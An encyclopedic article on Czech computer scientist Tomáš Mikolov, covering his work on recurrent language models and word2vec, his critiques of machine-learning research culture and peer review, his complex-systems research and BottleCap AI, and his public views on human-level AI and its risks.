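# Tomáš Mikolov's public statements on large language models and the future of AI

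## Who is Tomáš Mikolov, and what record is there of his statements?

Tomáš Mikolov (born 1982) is a Czech computer scientist who works on neural networks for language. At Google he led the work on word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, learned from the words around it. The Czech Technical University in Prague has described him as the most cited Czech scientist. Since he moved back to Prague in 2020, interviewers have asked him about large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next piece of text by training on very large amounts of it. They have also asked whether AI will match human intelligence, whether it is dangerous, and why Czech research has so little money for it. He tends to answer from his own experience of building language models.

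### From counting words to recurrent networks

A language model computes how probable each next word is, given the words so far. After "the cat sat on the", a good model assigns a high probability to "mat" and a very low one to "of". To generate text, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Long before today's chatbots, speech recognisers used such models to choose between sentences that sound alike.

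For decades the standard language model was the n-gram model, essentially a table of counts. With n = 3, the probability of a word is the number of times it followed the previous two words, divided by the number of times those two words occurred. If the training text contains "the cat" 200 times and "the cat sat" 10 times, "sat" gets 10/200, or 5%. The model doesn't use any words before those two. Counting "the cat sat" also doesn't improve its estimate for "the kitten sat".

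A recurrent neural network goes through a text one word at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, which serves as its memory. At each step it does roughly this:

new state = f(A × current word + B × old state)

A and B are grids of adjustable numbers (weights), and f is a simple function that keeps the results within bounds. The network uses the new state to compute a probability for each possible next word. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

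Mikolov described how he came to work on neural language models in a long January 2023 interview for BNVKI, the Benelux association for AI, on TU Delft's website. He built a recurrent language model for his master's thesis in Brno in 2006 and thought he had invented the idea, but Jeff Elman had used recurrent networks on small artificial languages around 1990, and Yoshua Bengio had published a neural language model of a different design in the early 2000s. Mikolov credits both, along with Matt Mahoney, whose data-compression programs he considers neural language models, though they weren't called that. Mikolov's first version performed better than n-grams but worse than a simpler kind of neural network. In the summer of 2007 he had his models generate text, saw that it was much more fluent than n-gram text, and decided that this approach was the future.

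Mikolov struggled to train his recurrent networks on large datasets. About 90% of his models trained well on a small dataset, but only something like 10% did on larger ones. He spent days looking for a bug before he found that a few huge gradients were wiping out the weights. A gradient is an estimate of how much a small change in a weight would alter the error, and training uses it to adjust that weight. In a recurrent network, calculating a gradient involves repeated multiplication back through all the earlier words, so it can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormous. Mikolov fixed the problem by capping gradients at a fixed limit. "Any mathematician seeing this trick would think it is horrible," he said, but the explosions were rare and a crude fix was enough.

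The gain was large. Researchers score language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is still choosing, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test that Mikolov himself prepared and put online, his models reached about 70, around half the figure for n-grams. (He reached it by combining several models, which later researchers stopped counting.)

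These are Mikolov's own recollections, a decade or more after the event. He told much the same story of disbelief, including a damning review from a local professor, in a 2021 interview for IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, but neither account includes the reviewer's side. The technical claims are better supported, because Mikolov published his code in 2010. He says that many people searched it for a bug that would explain his results and found none.

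### Word2vec and the king who became a queen

A neural language model produces word vectors as a by-product, because its first layer turns each word into a list of numbers. When Mikolov joined Google Brain, Google's AI research group, in 2012, colleagues there were training whole language models just to get these vectors. He thought this was wasteful because he estimated that 99.9% of the training time went on weights that had nothing to do with the vectors, and he knew from his master's thesis that a much smaller network would be enough.

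Word2vec is that smaller network. Every word starts with a random vector. The program moves through a text and at each position takes a word and a few of its neighbours. The skip-gram version predicts the neighbours from the word, and the continuous bag-of-words version predicts the word from the neighbours. After each prediction, the program shifts the vectors slightly so that words that occurred together score higher next time. "Cat" and "kitten" appear near similar words, so their vectors move closer together. Mikolov recalls training on hundreds of millions of words in a few hours on an ordinary desktop computer, and beating an internal Google model that had taken weeks on many machines. A conference rejected his first paper on the method, but the paper has since become one of the most cited in the field.

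Mikolov found the property that made word vectors famous shortly before he joined Google, while he was an intern at Microsoft Research under Geoffrey Zweig. He asked Zweig which word would be closest if you took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman". Zweig thought the idea was silly, but Mikolov had already checked the answer and took him to the computer to show him.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose each word has only two numbers, the first high for royal words and the second high for male ones:

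- king = (9, 8)
- man = (1, 9)
- woman = (2, 1)
- queen = (9, 1)
- apple = (0, 5)

Then king − man + woman = (9 − 1 + 2, 8 − 9 + 1) = (10, 0). Subtracting "man" removes the maleness and leaves the royalty, so the nearest word to (10, 0) is queen, about 1.4 away. King and woman are each about 8.1 away, and apple is about 11.2 away.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and patterns such as royalty or sex are spread across many of them rather than held in a single one. Mikolov himself acknowledges that the program has to leave the input words out of the search, "or else you would often end where you started". The vectors for "man" and "woman" lie close together, so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the result away from "king". He also recalled that when Zweig tried verb tenses and plurals, some of the analogies worked and some failed. Still, the results were far better than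 chance, and nobody had programmed the analogies in.

### Career, and the post in Prague

Mikolov took his doctorate at Brno University of Technology in 2012, after stays at Johns Hopkins University and in Bengio's group in Montreal and the internship at Microsoft. He then worked at Google Brain and, from 2014, at Facebook AI Research, where he helped to build fastText, a successor to word2vec that now covers 157 languages. In April 2020 he joined CIIRC, the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics, which is part of the Czech Technical University. (The institute's announcement places Google before Microsoft. Mikolov's own account has them the other way round.)

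Mikolov joined CIIRC CTU to work towards more general AI, not to build bigger language models. According to the institute's *Internationally acclaimed expert Tomáš Mikolov coming from Facebook AI to join CIIRC* (2020), his group would try to develop a system that gradually grows into "strong artificial intelligence", its term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. In the interview printed with the announcement, Mikolov argued that AI research had relied on shortcuts. His examples were a chess program that searches through millions of moves without understanding the game and fails if one rule changes, and a neural network that has seen a million cats and dogs but has to start learning again when shown a kitten. Researchers had hoped that techniques for narrow tasks would generalise, but he did not expect that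 "in the foreseeable future".

He proposed to work instead on complex systems, in which many simple elements interact under simple rules and produce complicated structures that nobody specified. He reasoned that life on Earth became more complex through evolution and that artificial intelligence might do the same. He said that nobody, including the famous researchers he had asked, knew how to make such a system work, and he called the search "something of a lottery". He compared it to the aeroplane, an idea people had for centuries before anyone got one off the ground. His confidence clearly came from having seen neural networks go from a discredited idea to a working one within his own career. That experience is a reason to try, but it is hardly evidence that complex systems will succeed too.

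One of his premises was that neural networks always rely on supervised learning, in which "you always have to tell the computer what to do". This already described language models poorly, because they take the correct answers from their training text, as his own models had done since 2006.

By 2026 Mikolov almost certainly no longer worked at CIIRC. CIIRC CTU's *Background to the departure of top scientist Mikolov* reports his decision to leave, five years after his return from the United States. The institute's *Question marks around Czech grants not only for AI research*, online by 25 April 2025, also treats his departure as fact and links it to his failure to win any significant grant. Some web pages still connect him with the university. CIIRC CTU's *Foundational AI Group* lists him as head of a research group, and *Tomas Mikolov*, a profile kept by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers,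 lists him as a fellow at the university. *Tomáš Mikolov*, a profile from RICAIP, the industrial research centre that funded his post, describes him as "currently on a leave of absence". But these pages are undated, and the RICAIP profile is old, since it places his 2012 doctorate "eight years ago". He may keep some formal tie to the university, but he now works elsewhere. Sedlák's *Prezident udělil české státní vyznamenání dvěma známým ajťákům*, an October 2026 report for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, names only BottleCap AI, the start-up Mikolov co-founded in 2025.

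A state honour prompted that report. On 28 October 2026 President Petr Pavel awarded Mikolov the Medal of Merit for services to the state in science and technology, at a ceremony that honoured 51 people, according to Novinky's *Prezident předal státní vyznamenání, oceněno bylo 51 osobností* (2026). Sedlák wrote that today's development of AI rests largely on Mikolov's work. This is generous but has some basis, since large language models still learn by predicting the next piece of text and still begin by turning each piece into a vector. Other researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design that most of these models use, in 2017, after Mikolov had left the company.

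### What he said, and in what form it survives

Mikolov's opinions are recorded mostly in interviews, and how reliable a given sentence is depends on who wrote it down. The printed interviews in English are the most reliable. Besides those already mentioned, they include *CEE Journey to AI Excellence* (2023), in which The Recursive, a news site on Central and Eastern European start-ups, asked him about funding, talent, regulation and ethics. Editors may have tidied these interviews, and the 2020 one is probably a translation from Czech, but they present his reasoning at length and under his name.

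Mikolov's own words are in the Czech recordings, but few readers abroad can follow them, and often only a headline circulates in English. *Czechcrunch podcast*, CIIRC CTU's notice of a 2020 recording, carries the title "Some startups talk about AI just to be cool". The link to the Czech original has *často* ("often") where the English has "some", which changes how harsh the remark is.

Summaries by other people are weaker evidence still. When Mikolov appeared on the Czech journalist Čestmír Strakatý's podcast in January 2024, CIIRC CTU shared the host's description, which includes the statement "AI is not a threat". This could mean that today's systems are harmless, that no AI will ever be dangerous, or that other dangers matter more. Mikolov had made a narrower claim in The Recursive a few months earlier. He compared the ethical problems of AI with those of the internet and smartphones,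 and said that such discussions should not be dismissed but that "the current level is overblown". The host's line gives a general idea of the conversation but is not reliable evidence of Mikolov's position. CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov Receives AI Awards 2024 for Lifetime Contribution to AI* (2024) calls for similar caution, because it paraphrases his speech about the lack of money for AI research and CIIRC CTU, as his employer, had its own interest in the subject.

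The TU Delft interview does not discuss ChatGPT, although it appeared on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Mikolov complains there about endless modifications of transformers in conference papers, so the interview should not be read as his verdict on chatbots. In The Recursive, by contrast, he refers to that year's "boom of language models".

The table lists Mikolov's main statements since 2020. It includes two items not yet described: a 2021 article about his career in Seznam Zprávy, a Czech news site, and a live debate at a film festival in Olomouc, which CIIRC CTU announced without summarizing what he said.

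| Date | Outlet | Language | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2020 | CIIRC CTU | English, probably translated | Return to Prague, basic research, complex systems | His own words in print |
| August 2020 | CzechCrunch podcast, via CIIRC CTU | Czech | Start-ups and AI | Recording |
| July 2021 | IEEE Signal Processing Society | English | Career, disbelief, evolution as a path to general AI | His own words in print |
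| October 2021 | Seznam Zprávy | Czech | Work in the United States, reasons for returning | Interview in print |
| January 2023 | TU Delft | English | Language models, word2vec, research culture | His own words in print |
| 2023 | The Recursive | English | Funding, talent, regulation, ethics | His own words in print |
| 2023 | Studio N podcast, via CIIRC CTU | Czech | How intelligent AI is and what it will bring | Recording of a live debate |
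| January 2024 | Čestmír Strakatý's podcast, via CIIRC CTU | Czech | Whether AI is a threat, Europe's lag, his disappointment | Recording, partly public; host's summary |
| November 2024 | AI Awards speech, via CIIRC CTU | English summary | Czech talent and lack of funding | Institute's summary |

Mikolov also spoke on the English-language podcast *AI and You* (2021), to the Czech news site iDNES (2022) and on the Czech television debate programme *Fokus Václava Moravce* (2023). He debated the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, and in autumn 2024 he took part in a talk with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He made an argument about existential risk in Prague in 2018, before this period.

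The list has no interview from 2025 or 2026. Sedlák reported the medal without quoting Mikolov, and CIIRC CTU's statement on his departure quotes the institute's scientific director rather than him. Most of Mikolov's recorded statements about language models therefore concern systems that are at least two years old.

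## What does he think is wrong with how language models are researched and built?

Mikolov thinks machine-learning researchers spend too much effort on making familiar models bigger and slightly better, and too little on new and simple ideas. He argued this at length in the 2023 interview with TU Delft.

### Algorithms before computing power

Mikolov thinks neural networks took off because he and other doctoral students of his generation worked out how to use them properly. He names Alex Krizhevsky, who got them to work on images, and George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, who did the same for speech recognition. By about 2015 the usual explanation for the networks' success was that computers had become fast enough and datasets large enough, which he calls "not the whole story". He considers more computing power "secondary" for researchers, though he accepts that it was crucial for industry.

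As evidence, he offers a thought experiment in which someone runs the language-model code he released in 2010 on the computers and datasets of the 1990s and beats the techniques of that decade by a large margin. He doesn't report having tried this. The result is plausible for small datasets, because capping the gradients takes very little code and needs no new hardware.

But his own story also shows that a better algorithm can make extra computing power more useful. The cap mattered because it let his networks learn from large datasets, which take more computing power to process. The transformer also made better use of computing power because, unlike a recurrent network, it can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Mikolov's claim therefore describes the early 2010s more convincingly than the years since.

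### Open code and its side effects

When Mikolov was a student, researchers commonly tested language models on private data and kept their code to themselves. He asked several of them for their datasets and got none. He also found people cheating, for example by comparing their models with weak ones or by tuning them on the test data. Nobody could check anyone else's results, and he thinks this is the main reason language modelling had made so little progress for decades.

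Word2vec is his best example of what open code can do. For six months after he put the paper online, hardly anyone noticed it. Google saw the code as a competitive advantage and wouldn't let him release it, and senior colleagues told him to stop asking. He found people higher up who got the release approved around August 2013, and interest soared.

He still supports open code, but he thinks it has made research less adventurous. A new student with an original model has to compete with models that many people have been improving for years. It is much easier to download one of those models, change a detail and publish the small gain. Mikolov says this "locks us in a local optimum", meaning a solution that no small change can improve, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

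He also blames a few dominant scientists. The field doubles in size every few years, so it is full of newcomers. He thinks they follow senior figures with strong opinions and large social-media audiences until the community resembles "some sort of a cult". His main example is generative adversarial networks (GANs), which he called "incredibly over-hyped". In a GAN, one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

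GANs are an awkward example of over-hyped work. NeurIPS (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the GAN paper its Test of Time award, which honours papers for their influence over ten years. By then the paper had more than 85,000 citations. The award doesn't refute him, because a method can be both influential and over-hyped. But word2vec won the same award a year earlier, and its win is some of the best evidence that reviewers had misjudged word2vec.

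Mikolov thinks money makes the problem worse. He compares a student competing with a technology company to an Olympic runner racing against people on bicycles. The student's paper may be rejected because its results aren't state of the art, even if its idea is better. He proposes that some benchmarks have a track where everyone submits code that trains within a set number of hours on a standard machine. Matt Mahoney had already considered computing limits in his data-compression contest.

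Mikolov concedes that rich teams would keep an advantage. If the limit were ten hours, a company with 1,000 machines could try 1,000 versions overnight and submit the best one, while a student with one machine could try two a day. A time limit would also favour ideas that work well on a small scale, because some methods only overtake their rivals with much more data and computing power than a ten-hour test allows.

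### Peer review and the word2vec rejection

Mikolov believes reviewers prefer complicated papers. He says that if two papers contain much the same idea but one adds a dozen unnecessary tweaks, a poor reviewer picks that one because it looks like more work. He thinks a simple idea that works is harder to find and worth more, and he wants machine learning to be more like physics, where researchers look for simple theories that explain a lot.

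His main example is the first word2vec paper. Yoshua Bengio suggested that he submit it to ICLR, a new conference Bengio was organizing, and Mikolov wrote it over the Christmas holidays. ICLR rejected it in 2013, although by his estimate the conference accepted about 70% of submissions that year. One reviewer objected that the model ignored word order, and another wanted him to cite certain papers more extensively. A workshop accepted the paper instead.

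Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues then extended the method in several ways in a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, which NeurIPS (then called NIPS) accepted. One extension skips many occurrences of very common words, which made training faster and the vectors better. The paper won the Test of Time award in 2023. It is not the paper that ICLR rejected, though both present the same basic method.

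This supports only part of his argument. The rejection was clearly a mistake in hindsight, but the complaint about citations had nothing to do with simplicity, and Mikolov admits that the paper "was not very well written". The complaint about word order fits his theory better, since dealing with it would have meant a more complicated model. He also mentions an experiment in which NIPS had separate groups of reviewers judge the same papers, and recalls that they agreed strongly only about the very poor ones. This suggests that decisions on the rest were partly luck, which is a different problem from a preference for complexity.

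Mikolov would improve reviewing by keeping a database that scores reviewers on how well they predict which papers succeed. He says a reviewer can now be wrong repeatedly and still get more papers to review. But success is hard to define. Scores based on Test of Time awards would come ten years late. If success meant citations, reviewers would be rewarded for guessing what the crowd will follow, and the crowd is what Mikolov complains about. A reviewer who had backed GANs in 2014 would have scored extremely well.

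Word2vec shows why citations are a doubtful measure. Church, then at IBM, argued in *Word2Vec*, a column he finished in 2016, that the method attracted so many citations because it had some promising early successes and left plenty for other people to do. Shared code and data also helped. By this account, part of word2vec's fame comes from the kind of follow-up work that Mikolov now finds unambitious.

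After the award, Mikolov sounded less sure that reviewers could do much better. In a statement published by CIIRC, he said the rejection had made him think about "how difficult it is for reviewers to predict the future impact" of papers. The institute's announcement credits word2vec with helping to lay the foundations for ChatGPT. Mikolov made the more modest claim that large language models would have developed more slowly without it.

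### The dispute over credit

The award also started a quarrel over credit for sequence-to-sequence learning, or seq2seq, a method Google later used to overhaul Google Translate. Mikolov claimed some of that credit in a Facebook post on 13 December 2023. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one recurrent network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and a second to turn those numbers into a sentence in another language. Mikolov says he had a similar idea before he joined Google Brain, which was to train a language model on sentences paired with their translations, then give it a new sentence and let it generate the translation. He says he told Sutskever and Le about this at Google, and that they left him out of their acknowledgements.

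The seq2seq paper does cite Mikolov's work on recurrent language models, and Sutskever co-wrote the word2vec paper that won the award. Mikolov and Le debated the matter around the time of the conference, according to Chartable's *NeurIPS 2023 Recap*. The claim depends on private conversations, so outsiders can't settle it.

In his post, Mikolov also complained that GloVe, a rival method for making word vectors, had copied many of word2vec's tricks. Richard Socher, one of GloVe's three creators, replied publicly three days later. He congratulated Mikolov and called the award well deserved, but said Mikolov was "Schmidhuber-ing a little", a reference to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher known for arguing that others' famous ideas had appeared earlier in his own work. Socher pointed out that the GloVe paper cites Mikolov seven times. He also defended its main idea of calculating the vectors from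 statistics for the whole text collection instead of from one example at a time, which made the method easier to scale up.

Socher argued more broadly that several people often have the same idea at about the same time, and that people mention many ideas long before anyone makes them work on a large scale. He had once invented a type of neural network, then discovered that it dated from the 1980s. He said the old version had never worked on realistic data.

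Mikolov's own account of the deep-learning boom supports Socher here. Mikolov credits his generation with getting neural networks to work, although the basic ideas were decades old. By the same standard, most of the credit for seq2seq belongs to the people who built it and showed that it worked. If Mikolov did suggest it to them, he still deserved a line in the acknowledgements. Both rivals have since won awards. In 2024 NeurIPS honoured seq2seq along with GANs, and ACL (2024), the main association for computational linguistics, honoured GloVe.

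### Models that grow more complex by themselves

Mikolov proposes studying complex systems as an alternative to improving transformers. He was already working on complex systems at Facebook before he returned to Prague. He told TU Delft that he suspects "understanding emergence is needed to solve AI". Emergence is the appearance of structures or abilities that aren't written into a system's rules. He had once hoped emergence would happen inside the memory of a recurrent network, but decided that the memory of typical networks was too limited.

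His standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, all the cells change at once according to two rules:

- A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours.

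Here are four steps of a pattern called a glider, with # for a live cell:

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come to life: one at the left of the second row and one below the middle of the glider. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. On an empty, endless grid it travels forever. The rules contain no instruction to move and involve no chance.

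Mikolov contrasts this with evolutionary algorithms, programs that make random changes to candidate solutions and keep the ones that score better on a fitness function. Suppose a candidate is a single number w and its fitness is −(w − 3)², which is highest at w = 3. The program starts at w = 0, with a fitness of −9. A random change to w = 1 raises the fitness to −4, so the program keeps the change. A change from there to w = 0.5 would lower the fitness to −6.25, so the program discards that change. Eventually w gets close to 3 and nothing new happens.

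Mikolov argues that an evolutionary algorithm does the same job as ordinary neural-network training, but by random guessing. Ordinary training calculates the gradient, which immediately gives the right direction for adjusting the network. He calls the evolutionary approach optimization rather than evolution, and says such programs "tend to stagnate rather quickly".

He is right about programs with a fixed goal, but not all evolutionary algorithms have one. Novelty Search, a method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The Game of Life can also stagnate. From a random start it usually settles into still or blinking patterns, with perhaps a few gliders. On a finite grid it must eventually repeat itself, because the number of possible patterns is finite (65,536 on a four-by-four grid) and each pattern always leads to the same next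 one.

Mikolov and his students used this repetition to study complex systems. In *Classification of Complex Systems Based on Transients*, Hudcova and Mikolov (2020) measured how long systems run on average before they enter a loop, and how that time grows with the system's size. They tested the method on the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each change according to their own state and the states of their two neighbours, under one of 256 possible sets of rules. The results agreed very well with the classes into which the physicist Stephen Wolfram had sorted these automata by hand. The method also worked on two-dimensional grids.

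Shortly before Mikolov left Facebook, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov tried to measure whether a system's patterns become more complex over time (*Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, 2019). One of their approaches used data compression, which shortens a file by finding regularities in it. With their measure, a computer could find systems that behaved like the Game of Life without a person checking them all. Some of the patterns resembled forms of artificial life.

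In another experiment, which addressed stagnation directly, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, 2022) scattered rewards at random and gave each one only to the first agent to collect it. Agents that copied others found no rewards left, so agents gained more by behaving differently. The method was much simpler than Novelty Search and did better in a maze, where a program that simply heads towards the exit can get stuck in a dead end. On Atari video games, it achieved results of similar quality with much less computing power.

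These results are useful, but they are a long way from an AI that grows more capable by itself. In his 2023 thesis, *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, Hugo Cisneros was still trying to identify systems with the potential for open-ended growth, which would keep producing new levels of complexity. He says only that the most complex and rapidly changing systems "may" have this property. None of this research produced a competitor to large language models.

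### BottleCap AI

Mikolov returned to language models with his next venture, BottleCap AI. His co-founder, Jaroslav Beck, had earlier co-founded the company behind the virtual-reality game Beat Saber. According to Slush's *Jaroslav Beck*, a speaker profile for a start-up conference, BottleCap AI builds smaller and faster models for businesses that care about speed and cost as much as capability. Startup Intros (2026) lists a $7.5 million seed round in January 2026, led by The Twenty Minute VC. Mikolov therefore now has a financial interest in the view that today's models waste computing power, although he held that view well before the company existed.

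Its ThinkingCap model came out on 6 July 2026, according to Featherless' *ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B* (2026). Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) of that reasoning costs computing power. BottleCap AI took Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further to reason more briefly. BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B*, the model's documentation, lists Mikolov and David Herel, from the maze experiment, among the authors. These are some of its results:

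| Test | Accuracy before → after | Average reasoning tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 85.5% → 83.8% | 10,777 → 3,351 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 88.0% → 84.7% | 39,277 → 27,388 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.7% → 84.3% | 15,744 → 10,158 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.3% → 96.5% | 3,175 → 648 |

The company advertises an average reduction of 50%. Across 12 tests unrelated to the training data, the reduction was 45.8%, and average accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.7%. Across seven tests that resembled the training data, including GSM8K, the reduction was 57.7%, and accuracy rose by one percentage point.

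The company averages the percentage saved on each question, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. On HMMT this gives 38%, but the total number of tokens fell by only 30%, which is closer to what a customer would save. The savings are still large, and an outside user has had similar success. In *Ornith-1.0-9B-ThinkingCap*, khudgins applied the method to a smaller coding model and reported 74% shorter reasoning on mathematics questions, with smaller savings on code.

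ThinkingCap is good evidence that a widely used kind of model wastes computation. But it is a modification of somebody else's transformer, made possible by open code, rather than the new paradigm Mikolov called for in 2023. He had complained that conferences were full of such modifications. ThinkingCap also makes a model cheaper to run but not cheaper to build, since Alibaba had already paid for the original training.

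### His doubts after the mathematics results of 2026

In 2023 Mikolov warned that the approaches everyone was extending "might be wrong", and suggested that systems that grow in complexity could make machine learning "truly creative". Since then, AI systems built on large language models have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

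This is hard to explain as mechanical searching. A computer can sometimes disprove a conjecture by trying cases until one fails, but djbinder found that only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

These results seriously weaken Mikolov's suggestion that the field was stuck on an approach with little room to improve. A better approach may still exist, but the one he doubted has improved much more than a reader of his interview would expect, and it didn't need a theory of emergence first. His claim that computing power was secondary also looks less useful as advice now, though it was about an earlier period.

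His complaints about waste and unfair competition are better supported. A model can solve a famous problem inefficiently, and ThinkingCap's results suggest that a lot of waste could still be cut. A university group also can't match the computing power of the companies behind the leading models, however good its ideas are. The mathematics results have little bearing on peer review either, because although software can check a proof, reviewers still have to guess whether a new kind of model will matter in ten years.

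## What does he say about human-level AI and its dangers?

Mikolov thinks people should build human-level AI and that they worry about it too much. His fullest argument for this dates from 2018, when he still worked at Facebook. Since he joined CIIRC, his recorded remarks on the danger have been short.

### Could failing to build AI be the greater danger?

Prague hosted a group of conferences on human-level AI from 22 to 25 August 2018, according to GoodAI's *How far we are from AGI?* (2018). On the last day, Mikolov responded to people who oppose developing AI because it might destroy humanity. He said this scenario came from science fiction and asked, "What if actually not achieving A.I. is the biggest existential threat for humans?"

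Mikolov gave his reasons in Mike Brown's *Not Creating A.I. May Be a Bigger Threat to Humanity*. He said that technology is getting more complex and that people are producing more artificial substances that could get into the environment. He also said that people are very bad at predicting what a decision will lead to in 20 or 30 years, and that AI might help them become much smarter.

He put it as a question, so it's unclear how firmly he believed it. As an argument, it needs three premises:

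1. Humanity faces other catastrophes, such as pollution whose effects nobody foresaw.
2. AI could help to avert them.
3. AI is less dangerous than the catastrophes it would avert.

Many people who fear AI would accept the first two premises. The conclusion depends on the third, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 10% without AI, and AI would cut that to 5%. If AI adds a 2% risk of its own, the total is about 7%, so building it makes people safer. If it adds a 10% risk, the total is 14.5%, so building it makes them less safe. The first two premises hold in both cases. With these numbers, AI is worth building only if its own risk is below about 5%.

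Mikolov said little in support of the third premise. A danger can appear in films and still be real. His remark about predictions also weakens his argument, because people who can't foresee the effects of a new chemical can hardly be sure that human-level AI will be safe.

Mikolov suggested that a symbiosis between people and machines could prevent computers from taking over, so he seems to have taken that possibility at least somewhat seriously. Elon Musk has made a similar case for his brain-implant company, Neuralink. In another 2018 interview, on the Czech programme DVTV, Mikolov accepted that more powerful technology brings more risk but said he was an optimist and that AI would be safer than weapons, according to alphai's *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!*.

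The standard reply to the 2018 argument is that delaying AI is different from abandoning it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an essay about technological progress as a whole, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for patience because humanity's future could be so long and large that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so he would agree with Mikolov that never developing advanced technology could be a disaster, though that is not a reason to hurry.

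In the example above, a 10% risk over a century is about 1% per decade, so waiting ten years adds roughly one percentage point of risk. If safety research in those years cut AI's own risk from 10% to 3%, the delay would be well worth it. Mikolov could answer that researchers might not use the time well, or that a rival country might not wait. Bostrom's figure also depends on caring as much about people in the distant future as about people alive now, some of whom might die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. These are reasonable objections to a particular delay, but they require an estimate of what it would achieve, which Mikolov's argument doesn't include.

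### How far away is it?

In his English-language interviews, Mikolov gives neither a date nor a probability for AGI. He came closest in the DVTV interview where, according to alphai's summary, he said AI, meaning a computer that can communicate like a human, was still a long way off and researchers might be "doing it all wrong". He was waiting for a breakthrough and didn't believe in gradual, ant-like improvement.

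By that definition, AI was much closer than he thought. Today's chatbots can hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject. The transformer was already a year old when he gave the interview, and much of the progress since then has come from making transformer models larger and training them better. AGI is a higher standard because it isn't limited to conversation.

Mikolov has been more specific about what is missing. In 2023 he told The Recursive that he wanted a research group to work on unsupervised learning (learning without labelled answers), long-term memory, spontaneous evolution and growth in complexity. The last two are part of his programme on complex systems. In TU Delft's *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*, he said the field needed new kinds of models and new ways to train and measure them.

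Of the other two, unsupervised learning is hardly missing any more, because language models already learn from unlabelled text. Long-term memory is a better example of what is missing. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can use something from last month's conversation only if a program has saved it and adds it to the text the model reads.

In *Short-term and Long-term Future of AI*, a recorded talk in Prague, Mikolov (2019) addressed how close researchers were to building robots smarter than humans and whether AI would destroy or save humanity. In 2024 he joined a recorded panel on AGI. CIIRC's *Mikolov, Urban and Goertzel in panel session "AI Horizonty"* lists the panel's topics, including whether AGI could help with climate change and poverty, but doesn't attribute an opinion to any speaker.

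### Terminators and smartphones

Mikolov's clearest statement about the dangers of AI during his years at CIIRC is in The Recursive. Asked about ethical dilemmas, he warned against "wide-eyed assumptions about AI being close to some Terminators", then compared AI with the internet, social networks and smartphones. The biggest threat he saw at the time was that American and Chinese companies would dominate the industry.

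Mikolov said only that killer robots were not "close", which is compatible with thinking that AI could become dangerous later. The stronger statement "AI is not a threat" in CIIRC's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý* is in the host's words.

The comparison with smartphones makes sense for many of the problems people had with AI in 2023, such as privacy, false information and students' cheating. Societies have dealt with similar problems before, usually late and imperfectly. But the comparison assumes that people can correct their mistakes afterwards, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe. It also assumes that AI will remain a tool that does roughly what its user tells it to.

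The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh might have pressed him on this in a debate. They discussed how smart AI really is and what goals Europe should have, according to České podcasty's *Artificial Intelligence, New Technologies and a New Social System?*. The published description of the 27-minute recording doesn't give either man's answers.

### The conversation with Rich Sutton

In autumn 2024 Mikolov talked with Rich Sutton at a public event in Prague, shortly after Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google the year before and was warning that AI could threaten humanity. Mikolov and Sutton both criticised these warnings, according to *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton*, a summary by Krutský (2024), an AI researcher who attended. They wondered why people fear AI, and whether it is just the next step in technological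 progress or something fundamentally different. The summary does not give their reasons in detail.

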